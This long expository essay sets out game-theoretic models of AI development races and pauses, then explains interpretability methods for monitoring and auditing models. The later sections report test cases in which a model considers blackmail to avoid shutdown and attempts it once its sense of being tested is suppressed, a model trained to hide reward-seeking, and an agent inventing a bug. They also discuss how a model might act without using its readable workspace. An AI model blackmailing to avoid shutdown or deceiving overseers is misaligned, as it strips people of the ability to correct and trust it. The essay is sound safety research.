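Slowing down lets a company reach each level of capability with more knowledge, but also makes it spend longer at that level. The "value of a month", V, is the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers H. At the racing speed, H is 1.39, which gives a 75% chance of catastrophe. V is 0.083, so a month's delay would lower that chance to about 73%.

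A company keeps speeding up until the value of a month is as large as its gain from arriving a month earlier. If one rule sets the same research share for every company, chosen to maximise their combined payoff, they stop at

V = r

where r is the monthly discount rate, the cost of getting the same money a month later. They all arrive together, so nobody gains an advantage by being early. Racing companies stop at

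V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of companies. Nr replaces r because each company counts only its own losses from the danger it adds, not its rivals'. The other term is the reward for beating rivals. The winner gets a share π of the industry's final value, and κ measures how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning.

With three companies and r at 0.25% a month, Nr is 0.75%. Gan sets π at 0.5 and κ at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. The reward for winning adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5% a month, for a total of 8.25%. This is 33 times the 0.25% at which companies under a common rule stop delaying. A racing company therefore turns down many delays that would benefit the industry as a whole.

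| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

If only one company slows to the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to just 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This achieves about 27% of the common rule's benefit. A voluntary promise by all three companies would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again. The White House accord of September 2026 does not limit speed.

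Companies publish their capability findings late and keep some research private. In theory, if they all published these findings immediately, none could get ahead, so they would also slow to the pace set by the common rule. But foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### More safety research in the same model

Gan also calculates what happens if every company has to spend more of its computing power on safety.

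| Safety research | Capability research when racing | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

In the model, five times as much computing power for safety lowers the racing risk by about 21 percentage points, while a common rule lowers it by 69. Taken at face value, this strongly suggests that competition matters more, but the result depends partly on the model's assumptions that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half has diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, five times the computing power makes learning only about 1.6 times as fast.

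Better ideas could reduce the risk more than extra computing power. If companies learned 25% more from each month of safety research and kept racing at the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But they would race faster because they had less to fear, so the risk would fall only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan considers, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

Even so, research compares well with moderate restraint. If safety research became twice as productive, the racing risk would fall to 44% after the companies had sped up, compared with 47% under the best common rule that delays AI by no more than a year. The 6% in the earlier table requires a delay of more than four years, far more restraint than most governments or companies have proposed.

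The delay is also valuable only because research continues during it. At a constant rate of learning, safety knowledge reduces the danger to about 21% of what it would otherwise be by the end of an 18-month race, and to about 0.3% after 69 months. If companies learned nothing about safety, delay would only lengthen people's exposure to dangerous systems, and companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. The formula then gives a catastrophe risk of more than 99% at the usual racing speed.

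| | No safety learning | Learning at the assumed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | Over 99% | 75% |
| Common rule | No benefit from delay | 6% |

Supporters of racing would question the assumption that researchers learn as much each month from weaker systems as from stronger ones. The general model allows the rate of learning to depend on capability, but the calculations keep it constant. If the important safety problems appear only in very capable systems, most of the extra months would come too early to help much.

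Another simplification has the opposite effect. In the model, total computing power doubles every six months, but safety learning does not speed up as it grows. If 5% of a much larger supply could do much more safety research, a long delay would be worth even more than Gan calculates.

### How much the numbers can prove

The 75% risk, the 18-month takeoff and the three companies come from a worked example in *How to Pace the US Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and scenarios about AI. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as predictions.

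The racing speed is also an input. Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, then chose κ to make the model produce that result. The 7.5% reward for winning therefore follows from the assumed speed and is not independent evidence that companies care that much about winning.

If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The relative reduction is still large, but the absolute reduction is 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value of κ can explain the assumed racing speed. Surveys of AI researchers cited in the paper give median risks of 5% to 10%, though they did not ask researchers to assume a race through takeoff at full speed.

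The model also leaves out foreign rivals and counts danger only until the end of takeoff. That cutoff makes sense if an AI that surpasses human scientists is still under control and can help align its successors. If the worst danger comes from those successors, as MIRI believes, even the common rule's 6% is far too optimistic.

### Whether danger makes rivals slow down

Companies in Gan's model choose one research share and keep it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. As in Carlsmith's model, there is no danger until a firm's capability exceeds what people can make safe, and a disaster would end both firms' profits.

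Firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does. Let α measure how much a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β how much its rival's progress lowers them. Two thresholds determine which behaviour can last:

- If the hazard (the rate at which disaster strikes once firms leave the safe zone) is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last, and constant racing cannot.
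- Between the two, either can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

The table gives an example with a constant hazard of 0.4, α at 2 and β at 1.

| Speed of safety progress | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Either |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

The danger and the firms' rivalry are the same in every row. Faster safety research alone moves the firms from racing to pacing, because it lets a cautious firm grow almost as fast as a reckless one. In the middle row, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down. They need a reason to trust each other, which research by itself does not provide.

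Gan finds that better safety research makes companies race faster, but Gan's model assumes a different kind of progress from Fudenberg and Koh's. In Gan's model, research makes every speed somewhat less dangerous, so companies have less reason to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's, research raises the level of capability that is completely safe, which gives companies a reason to stay below it. A method that makes systems safe up to a known level should therefore restrain a race more than one that slightly reduces the risk at every speed.

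The models also differ on whether openness makes a race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams at full enmity face a 50% chance of disaster if they know nothing about anyone's capabilities and 67% if they know everything. The teams choose their safety levels only once, so the weaker team mainly uses information to work out how far it must cut safety to win. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Their result seems the more relevant of the two for AI companies and states, which can watch each other and respond over months or years.

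Researchers also disagree about whether greater danger discourages racing. Fudenberg and Koh find that it does. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that it does not once a winner-takes-all race is under way.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company that deploys a system first has a 70% chance of a prize worth 10 and a 30% chance of a catastrophe worth −100. Deploying is worth 7 − 30 = −23. If the company waits, its rival deploys an equally dangerous system, and the company gets no prize but still faces the same chance of catastrophe, which is worth −30. Deploying is better by 7. If the catastrophe is worth −1,000, the two values are −293 and −300, and deploying is still better by 7 because the company faces the same danger either way.

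Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of conditions in which rivals deploy even though they expect to end up worse off, and finds that this region grows with the harm a catastrophe would do. Warning disasters would not stop such a race either. This challenges Amodei's hope that clear evidence of deception might persuade developers to slow down.

But the danger cancels out only if the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system whatever the company does. It doesn't cancel out if waiting makes the rival wait too, or gives both time to make their systems safer. In a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, stable cooperation is possible when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins. Both could be right, in which case warnings are most useful early, while each side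 still believes the other might stop.

### Restraint between countries

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same danger formula to two countries, one six months ahead of the other. It uses another assumption from the AI Futures Project: if the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up instead of six, because it has less and less left to learn from the leader. This implies that the follower initially makes 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. It would also make a lead last longer than in the earlier example, where China caught up at America's old pace.

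The chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race at full speed. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29%, and a pause by both lowers it to 27%. In this scenario, then, an agreement adds very little during the first year. After that, the leader cannot keep pausing alone without being overtaken, whereas a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%. (These figures include danger from the follower and are not comparable with those for three companies.)

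They also depend on the assumption that the danger from both countries ends when one of them completes takeoff, perhaps because the winner can stop the loser's project. If the loser continues, the risk is 79% even after a 24-month joint pause. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader, so its takeoff is still very dangerous. Sharing safety research with a rival could therefore be as important as persuading it to pause.

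A long pause is also hard to sustain. Computing power keeps growing, so the longer a joint pause lasts, the faster a follower that cheats can catch up. It needs 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months a year later and 5.7 months after two years. The leader has to discover the cheating and respond within that time.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. If w is the time left to respond, in months, the monitoring needed to make cheating unattractive is

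ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w

measured in expected discoveries a month. Each unit of monitoring costs 27, and a country gains only 1.5 from cooperating, so it will pay for at most 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. The agreement therefore needs a response time of at least 0.383 / 0.056, or about 6.9 months, and the time available falls below that after 18.9 months.

The agreement could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, and 25.5 months if both countries committed to matching safety research. If monitoring cost twice as much, neither country would have enough reason to sign. The payoffs are invented and the durations are much too precise, but the model gives a clear reason to think technical progress could determine how long a political agreement survives.

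### Greenblatt's estimates

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, depends on an agreement lasting much longer than that. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and both countries open their research to examination.

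Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who worked on the scenario, has estimated how much such a plan would help. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) gives the chance that misaligned AI takes over under different levels of political will.

- Under Plan A, a strong international agreement allows a slowdown, and the risk is about 7%.
- Under Plan D, roughly ten people in each company work on safety measures with limited computing power, and the risk is about 45%.
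- Under Plan E, almost nobody makes a serious effort, and the risk is about 75%.

Plans B and C involve less political will than Plan A but more than Plan D.

By July 2026, Greenblatt had raised his figure for Plan A to about 19% and still put Plan D at about 45%, so the benefit of moving from Plan D to Plan A had shrunk from 38 percentage points to 26. He still expects an agreement to help a great deal, but a revision this large is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact numbers.

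Plans E and D differ by 30 points in the 2025 estimates. This difference gets less attention than the one between Plans D and A, which people often cite to show how much political will matters. A small team inside each company therefore achieves nearly as much as moving from Plan D to an international agreement, or slightly more if we use Greenblatt's revised figure for Plan A and his figure for Plan E has not changed. Such a team needs some support from its company, but far less than a treaty needs from two governments. Greenblatt concluded that people should mainly try to improve the outcome under Plans C and D, which depends heavily on the companies' staff and leaders.

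### Time and the research done in it

Greenblatt's estimates do not show how much of Plan A's benefit comes from the extra time. Plan A gives researchers more time, but also more support and more opportunity to use existing safety measures. To separate these effects, he would also have to estimate the risk with a long delay but little extra research, and with much more research but no delay.

Suppose the risk would fall from 45% to 40% with only the delay, to 35% with only the extra research, and to 19% with both. If the delay is counted first, it accounts for 5 points of the reduction and research for 21. If research is counted first, it accounts for 10 points and the delay for 16. Neither order is more correct, because 11 of the 26 points come only from having both.

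Gan runs into the same problem when dividing the effects of competition between the contest for the prize and companies' disregard for the harm they do to one another. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap between the risk under racing and the risk under the common rule if it is removed first, but only 39% if it is removed second.

Gan's formula has separate terms for time and learning, but the rate of learning comes from another combined judgement. The AI Futures Project thought that a "safety-case regime", in which outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government would limit it, would lower the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan attributes the whole improvement to safety knowledge gained during a 12-month pause, and derives a learning rate of 0.086 a month from that. If some of the improvement came from the government stopping the most reckless projects, researchers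 learn more slowly than the model assumes, and each month of delay reduces the risk by less.

There is no measurement of how much a month of safety research reduces the danger while capability stays the same. A pause of a year or two could be enough to prevent a catastrophe if the reduction is large, but if it is close to zero, even Plan A's five-year pause would mostly delay the catastrophe.

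## How interpretability looks inside a model and what it offers for control

Research produces specific methods with different uses, whereas Gan treats safety knowledge as a single stock that grows every month. Some interpretability methods can reveal what a model is representing even when nobody knows what to look for. Others monitor for one known sign of danger or change how the model behaves.

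### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of stages called layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers called an activation. At the first layer, the list does little more than identify the token. Each layer adds information, and the model uses the list at the final layer to score every token that could come next. Interpretability researchers mostly want to know what the lists in between represent.

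A list of two numbers, such as (3, 4), gives a direction and a length on a flat page, so mathematicians treat it as an arrow, or vector. Activations have thousands of numbers, but the geometry is the same. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, and researchers call such a direction a feature. To read how strongly a concept is present, they multiply each number in the activation h by the matching number in the direction d and add up the results:

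strength = h · d = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

A neuron, the unit that produces a single number, is simpler to interpret when it stands for one concept. According to Amodei, researchers found some neurons like this in vision models between 2014 and 2020, including one that detected cars by the wheels below them. Most neurons in language models, though, responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts because of superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by having the concepts share them.

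Suppose a model has only two neurons but has to represent three concepts: dogs, taxes and the colour red. It can represent them as directions spaced evenly around a circle, with dogs at (1, 0), taxes at (−0.5, 0.87) and red at (−0.5, −0.87). When several concepts are present, the activation is the sum of their directions.

| Concepts present | Activation | Reading for dogs | Reading for taxes | Reading for red |
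|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Dogs and taxes | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we ignore negative readings, the first row is exactly right. The second row shows the right concepts at half their strength, and in the third row the concepts cancel out. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are present at once, which is usually true because most concepts have nothing to do with most texts.

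The example also shows why single neurons are hard to interpret. The first neuron gives −0.5 for both taxes and red, so nobody could tell the two apart by watching that neuron alone.

### Sparse autoencoders

We could read the concepts in the example because we knew their directions. In a real model, researchers have to discover them, and the main tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on a very large number of activations. It turns each activation h into a list of feature strengths f, then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

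f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W₁ and W₂ are tables of numbers that the network learns, and b₁ and b₂ are lists that it learns. The list f is usually much longer than h, so there is room for more features than neurons. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

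The first term measures how badly the network rebuilds the activation. The second penalises it for using many features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. (Researchers also fix the length of each direction, because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.)

The penalty matters because the same activation can have several explanations. The three directions in the example add up to zero, so (1, 0) could mean dogs at strength 1, or dogs at strength 2 with taxes and red at strength 1 each. Both explanations rebuild the activation perfectly, but the strengths add up to 1 in the first and 4 in the second. If λ is 0.1, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.4, so training favours the simpler explanation.

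The features come without names, so researchers work out what each one represents by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. AI systems now do much of this labelling. Some features are surprisingly subtle. Amodei mentions one for "genres of music that express discontent" and another for hedging or hesitating, whether literally or figuratively. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case researchers had found at most about 3% of those in Claude 3 Sonnet.

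Sparse autoencoders could help auditors find a hidden goal in a model before a company releases it. The auditors would give the model ordinary tasks and look for features that should not be active, such as one for deceiving the user when the user has asked for a recipe. They would not have to guess the goal in advance, but they could find it only if the autoencoder had learned a relevant feature. Researchers are still improving the method, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduced a version called a turn-averaged sparse autoencoder in June.

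### Circuit tracing

A list of active features shows which concepts are present but not how the model uses them. Circuit tracing starts with a prompt and the model's answer and produces a diagram, called an attribution graph, of which features led to which others.

Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature through a "located within" circuit, and "Texas" and "capital" then activate "Austin". The model identifies the state as an intermediate step, although the word "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer.

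To draw the diagram, researchers approximate the model's calculation on that prompt as a set of simple sums. The contribution of one feature to another is its strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these features feed into "Austin":

| Feature | Strength | Weight of its connection to "Austin" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
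| Capital | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Dallas | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

"Texas" contributes two thirds of the total of 1.2, while "Dallas" contributes mostly indirectly, by activating "Texas". These weights hold only for this prompt, so the diagram explains one answer rather than the whole model. Researchers can test the diagram by changing a feature. If they replace "Texas" with "California" and the answer becomes "Sacramento", the diagram is probably right about that step.

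Interpretability could provide evidence that justifies a pause. Suppose a model deletes a company's files during a test. It may have misunderstood an instruction, which developers could probably fix, or it may have been trying to destroy evidence of an earlier action. The deletion looks the same in both cases, but a diagram showing that features for concealment contributed to the decision would give the company a much stronger reason to pause. Producing such diagrams takes a lot of work. As of April 2025, researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

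### Probes

When researchers already know what they are looking for, they can use a simpler method. A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from an activation, such as whether the model is lying. The usual kind is linear:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

The probe takes the activation h and returns p, the estimated probability that the property is present. The list w gives the direction along which the probe measures the activation, and b shifts the threshold. If w is (2, −1) and b is −1, an activation of (2, 0.5) gives w · h + b = 4 − 0.5 − 1 = 2.5, so p is about 92%. An activation of (0.5, 1) gives −1, so p is about 27%.

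Researchers train a probe on examples with known answers. They might collect activations from a model while it tells the truth and while it lies, label the lies 1 and the true statements 0, and adjust w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. A quicker method subtracts the average activation for true statements from the average for lies and uses the difference as w.

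Probes are well suited to monitoring a model while it runs because each reading takes one multiplication for each number in the activation, far less computation than producing a token. A company could check every token and stop the model, or alert a person, whenever p passed some limit.

Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, which limits it in two ways. It can detect only the property labelled in those examples, so a probe for lying might miss a model that plans a theft without saying anything false. It also finds only a correlation, so the information it detects may be present in the activation without affecting what the model does.

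### Steering

Researchers can also change an activation. To strengthen a concept they add its direction v to the activation, and to weaken it they subtract:

new h = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α weakens the concept. If v has length 1, researchers can remove the concept by setting α to −(h · v), the negative of the current reading. The model then continues its calculation from the altered activation.

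The best-known demonstration is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude in which Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model then mentioned the bridge repeatedly, even in unrelated conversations.

Steering could change a dangerous tendency without retraining the model, perhaps by weakening a feature for deceiving users. It also lets researchers test what a feature does, because changing the feature and watching how the model's behavior changes gives better evidence than observing that the feature and the behavior occur together.

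Superposition limits how precise steering can be. In the example with two neurons, adding the direction for taxes to an activation for dogs gives (0.5, 0.87), which raises the reading for taxes but also halves the reading for dogs. Real models have far more neurons, so any two features usually interfere less, but strong steering can still disturb concepts that researchers meant to leave alone.

### The J-space

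In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues presented a way to read an activation as a list of words. They were looking for an equivalent of what neuroscientists call the global workspace, the small part of the brain's activity that a person can describe and reason with while the rest runs automatically. They therefore searched Claude for concepts it could put into words if asked, whether or not it was about to say them.

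Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, depends on a matrix that records how much each number in the output changes when someone nudges each number in the input. The researchers build one for each layer by nudging activations at that layer and calculating the effect on the final layer, both at the same token and at all later ones. They then average over a thousand prompts:

J = average of (change in final activation / change in activation at this layer)

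The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves the model's general tendency to say a word when a given direction is active. To read a new activation h, the researchers multiply it by J, apply the model's own procedure for turning a final activation into token scores, and sort the scores to get a ranked list of words. In effect, this provides a probe for every word in the model's vocabulary without labeled examples.

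Only about two dozen of these word directions are strongly active at a time. The J-space is the set of activations that researchers can build by adding a small number of word directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in a model's activations.

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the researchers gave it the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the J-lens at the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activation and left everything else unchanged, the model answered 6 instead of 8.

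They repeated this with 50 questions that needed one unstated intermediate step. Swapping the intermediate concept produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. This swap took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model computes the animal first and then the number. That is evidence against the objection that the direction for "spider" already contains some "8", so that the swap simply inserts a new answer.

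Another experiment tested whether different parts of the model use the same concept. Swapping "France" for "China" made the model give Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The failures mostly involved concepts that were only faintly present in the J-space before the swap, so the model may store them in a form the lens does not capture.

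The most important result for control is that the model can do some tasks without relying on the J-space. The researchers showed the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports a broader test that removed the most active J-space contents throughout a text. The model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

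This is encouraging because a dangerous plan in a new situation would probably need multi-step reasoning, which might have to pass through the part of the model that people can read. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that a model could carry out a well-practised misaligned behaviour automatically, without using the J-space, just as it does when it continues a Spanish passage.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues assessed the findings. One of them, Neel Nanda, leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, so the J-space is unlikely to be peculiar to Claude. He expects the lens to be moderately useful in audits, mainly for suggesting explanations that auditors had not thought of, but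 also to produce many false positives. He found that it worked well when built from just ten short prompts.

### Reading and changing intentions with the J-lens

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" as the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the scenario as a test.

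The researchers then removed the directions for about 30 words connected with testing and ran the scenario again. In its reasoning, the model called the scenario a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%), up from none of 180. The model still refused in most runs, often because it judged blackmail to be wrong, but part of its good behaviour evidently depended on suspecting a test. The 7% is a poor estimate of how often it would attempt blackmail in a real situation, since removing so many directions may affect more than the suspicion. Even so, testing the model's behaviour alone would have missed the problem.

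The lens can also show signs of a model's goal during unrelated tasks. Other researchers had trained one model to seek high scores from a flawed scoring system and to hide this from users. When the model was asked ordinary questions, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of its answers. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden goal.

The same research led to a new way of changing a model's tendencies. If a model reasons using things it might say, teaching it what to say when asked to reflect may also change how it reasons when nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through ten thousand tasks with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They trained it only on good answers to those questions, not on the tasks themselves.

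They then tested it on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, and asked it for a progress report. Reports scored from 0 for a full admission to 1 for presenting the bug as real. The training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody asked the model to reflect. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had also become more active in its J-space. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words, the score rose to 0.22, so the training seems to have worked largely by putting those concepts into the model's silent reasoning. On a second test of deception, removing the directions reversed only about half of the improvement.

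Amodei's warning against training on the results of a scan applies only partly here, because the researchers did not reward the model for what appeared in the J-lens. But they filled its J-space with words about honesty, so finding those words in a later audit would be weaker evidence that the model was honest.

### Descriptions in plain language

The J-lens gives single words, so a reader has to notice that "prompt" and "injection" belong together. The reader also cannot tell how the concepts relate, such as who is deceiving whom when "user", "model" and "deceive" all appear. Other researchers have trained language models to describe activations in sentences.

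Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers train both to reduce the average error:

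loss = average of ‖h − rebuilt h‖²

This uses the same idea as a sparse autoencoder, with a paragraph of text in place of the list of feature strengths. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstructor cannot recover it. Before the main training, the researchers train both copies on summaries of the text that produced each activation, because otherwise the verbalizer writes nonsense.

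The measure of success is the share of variation explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. This share starts at 0.3 to 0.4 and reaches 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.75, the remaining error is a quarter of the error from always guessing the average.

The loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the researchers tested whether the descriptions correspond to anything the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The description at the end of that line suggested that the model was already planning to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. They edited the description to be about a mouse, with "house" and "cheese" replacing the related details, and ran both descriptions through the reconstructor. Steering the model along the difference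 between the two results changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

The descriptions have also helped to explain a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. They suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. Developers could then remove the cause of the fault from the training data.

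Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports using the method to look for a model's unspoken suspicions that it was being tested. The method's descriptions showed signs of suspicion in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions and on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The signs also became less common when researchers made a test more realistic. Both patterns are what we would expect if the method works, although nobody can check the figures against what the model "really" believed.

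The method also helped auditors find a hidden motivation that Anthropic had planted in a model, though they still failed in most attempts. Its descriptions sometimes contain invented details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust themes that recur across neighbouring tokens more than any single claim.

In related work, Karvonen and colleagues trained "activation oracles", models that answer questions about an activation. An auditor can ask an oracle about a specific concern, but training one requires examples for which researchers already know the answers. Chalnev independently developed a method very similar to natural language autoencoders, which makes it more likely that the approach works outside Anthropic.

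### What each use requires

The methods suit different tasks because the tasks make different demands.

| Use | Most suitable methods | What the use requires |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a hidden goal before release | Sparse autoencoders, J-lens, natural language autoencoders | Discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for |
| Watching a model while it runs | Probes, J-lens | Readings cheap enough to take at almost every token |
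| Changing a tendency | Steering, reflection training | Leaving the model's other abilities intact |
| Giving evidence for a pause | Circuit tracing, J-space swaps | Showing that a concept affected what the model did |

Some combinations of methods are too expensive for routine use. A natural language autoencoder produces hundreds of tokens about each activation. At 300 tokens per description, describing one activation for every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take three million tokens. Few companies would pay for that in normal use, least of all one in a close race. A company could instead run a probe on every conversation and generate detailed descriptions only for those the probe flags.

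The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* suggests further uses for the United States government to fund. Interpretability might help developers correct outdated facts in a model, make it forget dangerous knowledge and block jailbreaks. Developers can already attempt the first two, but the changes often damage the model's performance elsewhere, and knowing where a model stores a fact could make them more precise. The memo also recommends that federal agencies prefer more interpretable systems when they buy AI for important tasks. This would give companies a commercial reason to do the research, although there is no agreed way yet to measure how interpretable a system is. (Inspectors might one day use the same tools to check compliance with a treaty.)

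Providing evidence for a pause may be the easiest of these uses to achieve with imperfect tools. If researchers find that a model is planning to deceive its developers, and that its behaviour changes when they remove the plan, they have a reason to stop even if they understand nothing else about the model. Finding no such plan is much weaker evidence for continuing, because their tools may be unable to detect one. Interpretability is therefore likely to give companies good reasons to stop well before it can give them good reasons to continue, though companies in a race will want reasons to continue more.

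### Full understanding or useful tools

Researchers disagree about how much of a model they need to understand. The ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer it fully enough to explain any behaviour by what its parts compute. Amodei's "MRI for AI" is close to this, since he wants one scan to reveal a wide range of problems.

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the Google DeepMind team had moved away from that aim over the previous year. They now choose problems that matter for making AGI go well and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for the real problem. They also recommend "method minimalism", which means starting with simple methods such as prompting, probing, steering or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing something more complicated only when those have failed.

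Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, says that identifying 90% of the concepts a model uses 90% of the time should help people manage, if imperfectly, as long as they combine interpretability with other safeguards.

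How reliably interpretability tools catch a harmful plan depends on which concepts they miss. Suppose the tools cover 90% of a model's concepts and detect each covered concept 90% of the time. If a harmful plan is active at five separate moments and the tools cover it, the chance that they miss it all five times is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they don't cover it, they miss it every time. The overall chance of missing the plan is therefore about 10%, almost all of it from gaps in coverage. Combining methods with different gaps would help more than using one method more often.

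Critics of the pragmatic aim worry about judging research by its immediate results. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* grants that pure research is hard to defend when safety is urgent, but objects to measuring success by a chosen score. A method can raise the score for reasons that will not hold in a more capable model, and researchers who do not understand why it works may not notice. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful, just as Newton could not have predicted the uses of mechanics.

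The J-lens offers some support for both curiosity-driven and practical research. It came out of a broad scientific question about how models organise their thoughts, but it needs few resources, auditors can use it now, and the researchers tested it on practical tasks. Nanda and colleagues allow for curiosity-driven work, and advise researchers to set a time limit and then check the result on a proxy task.

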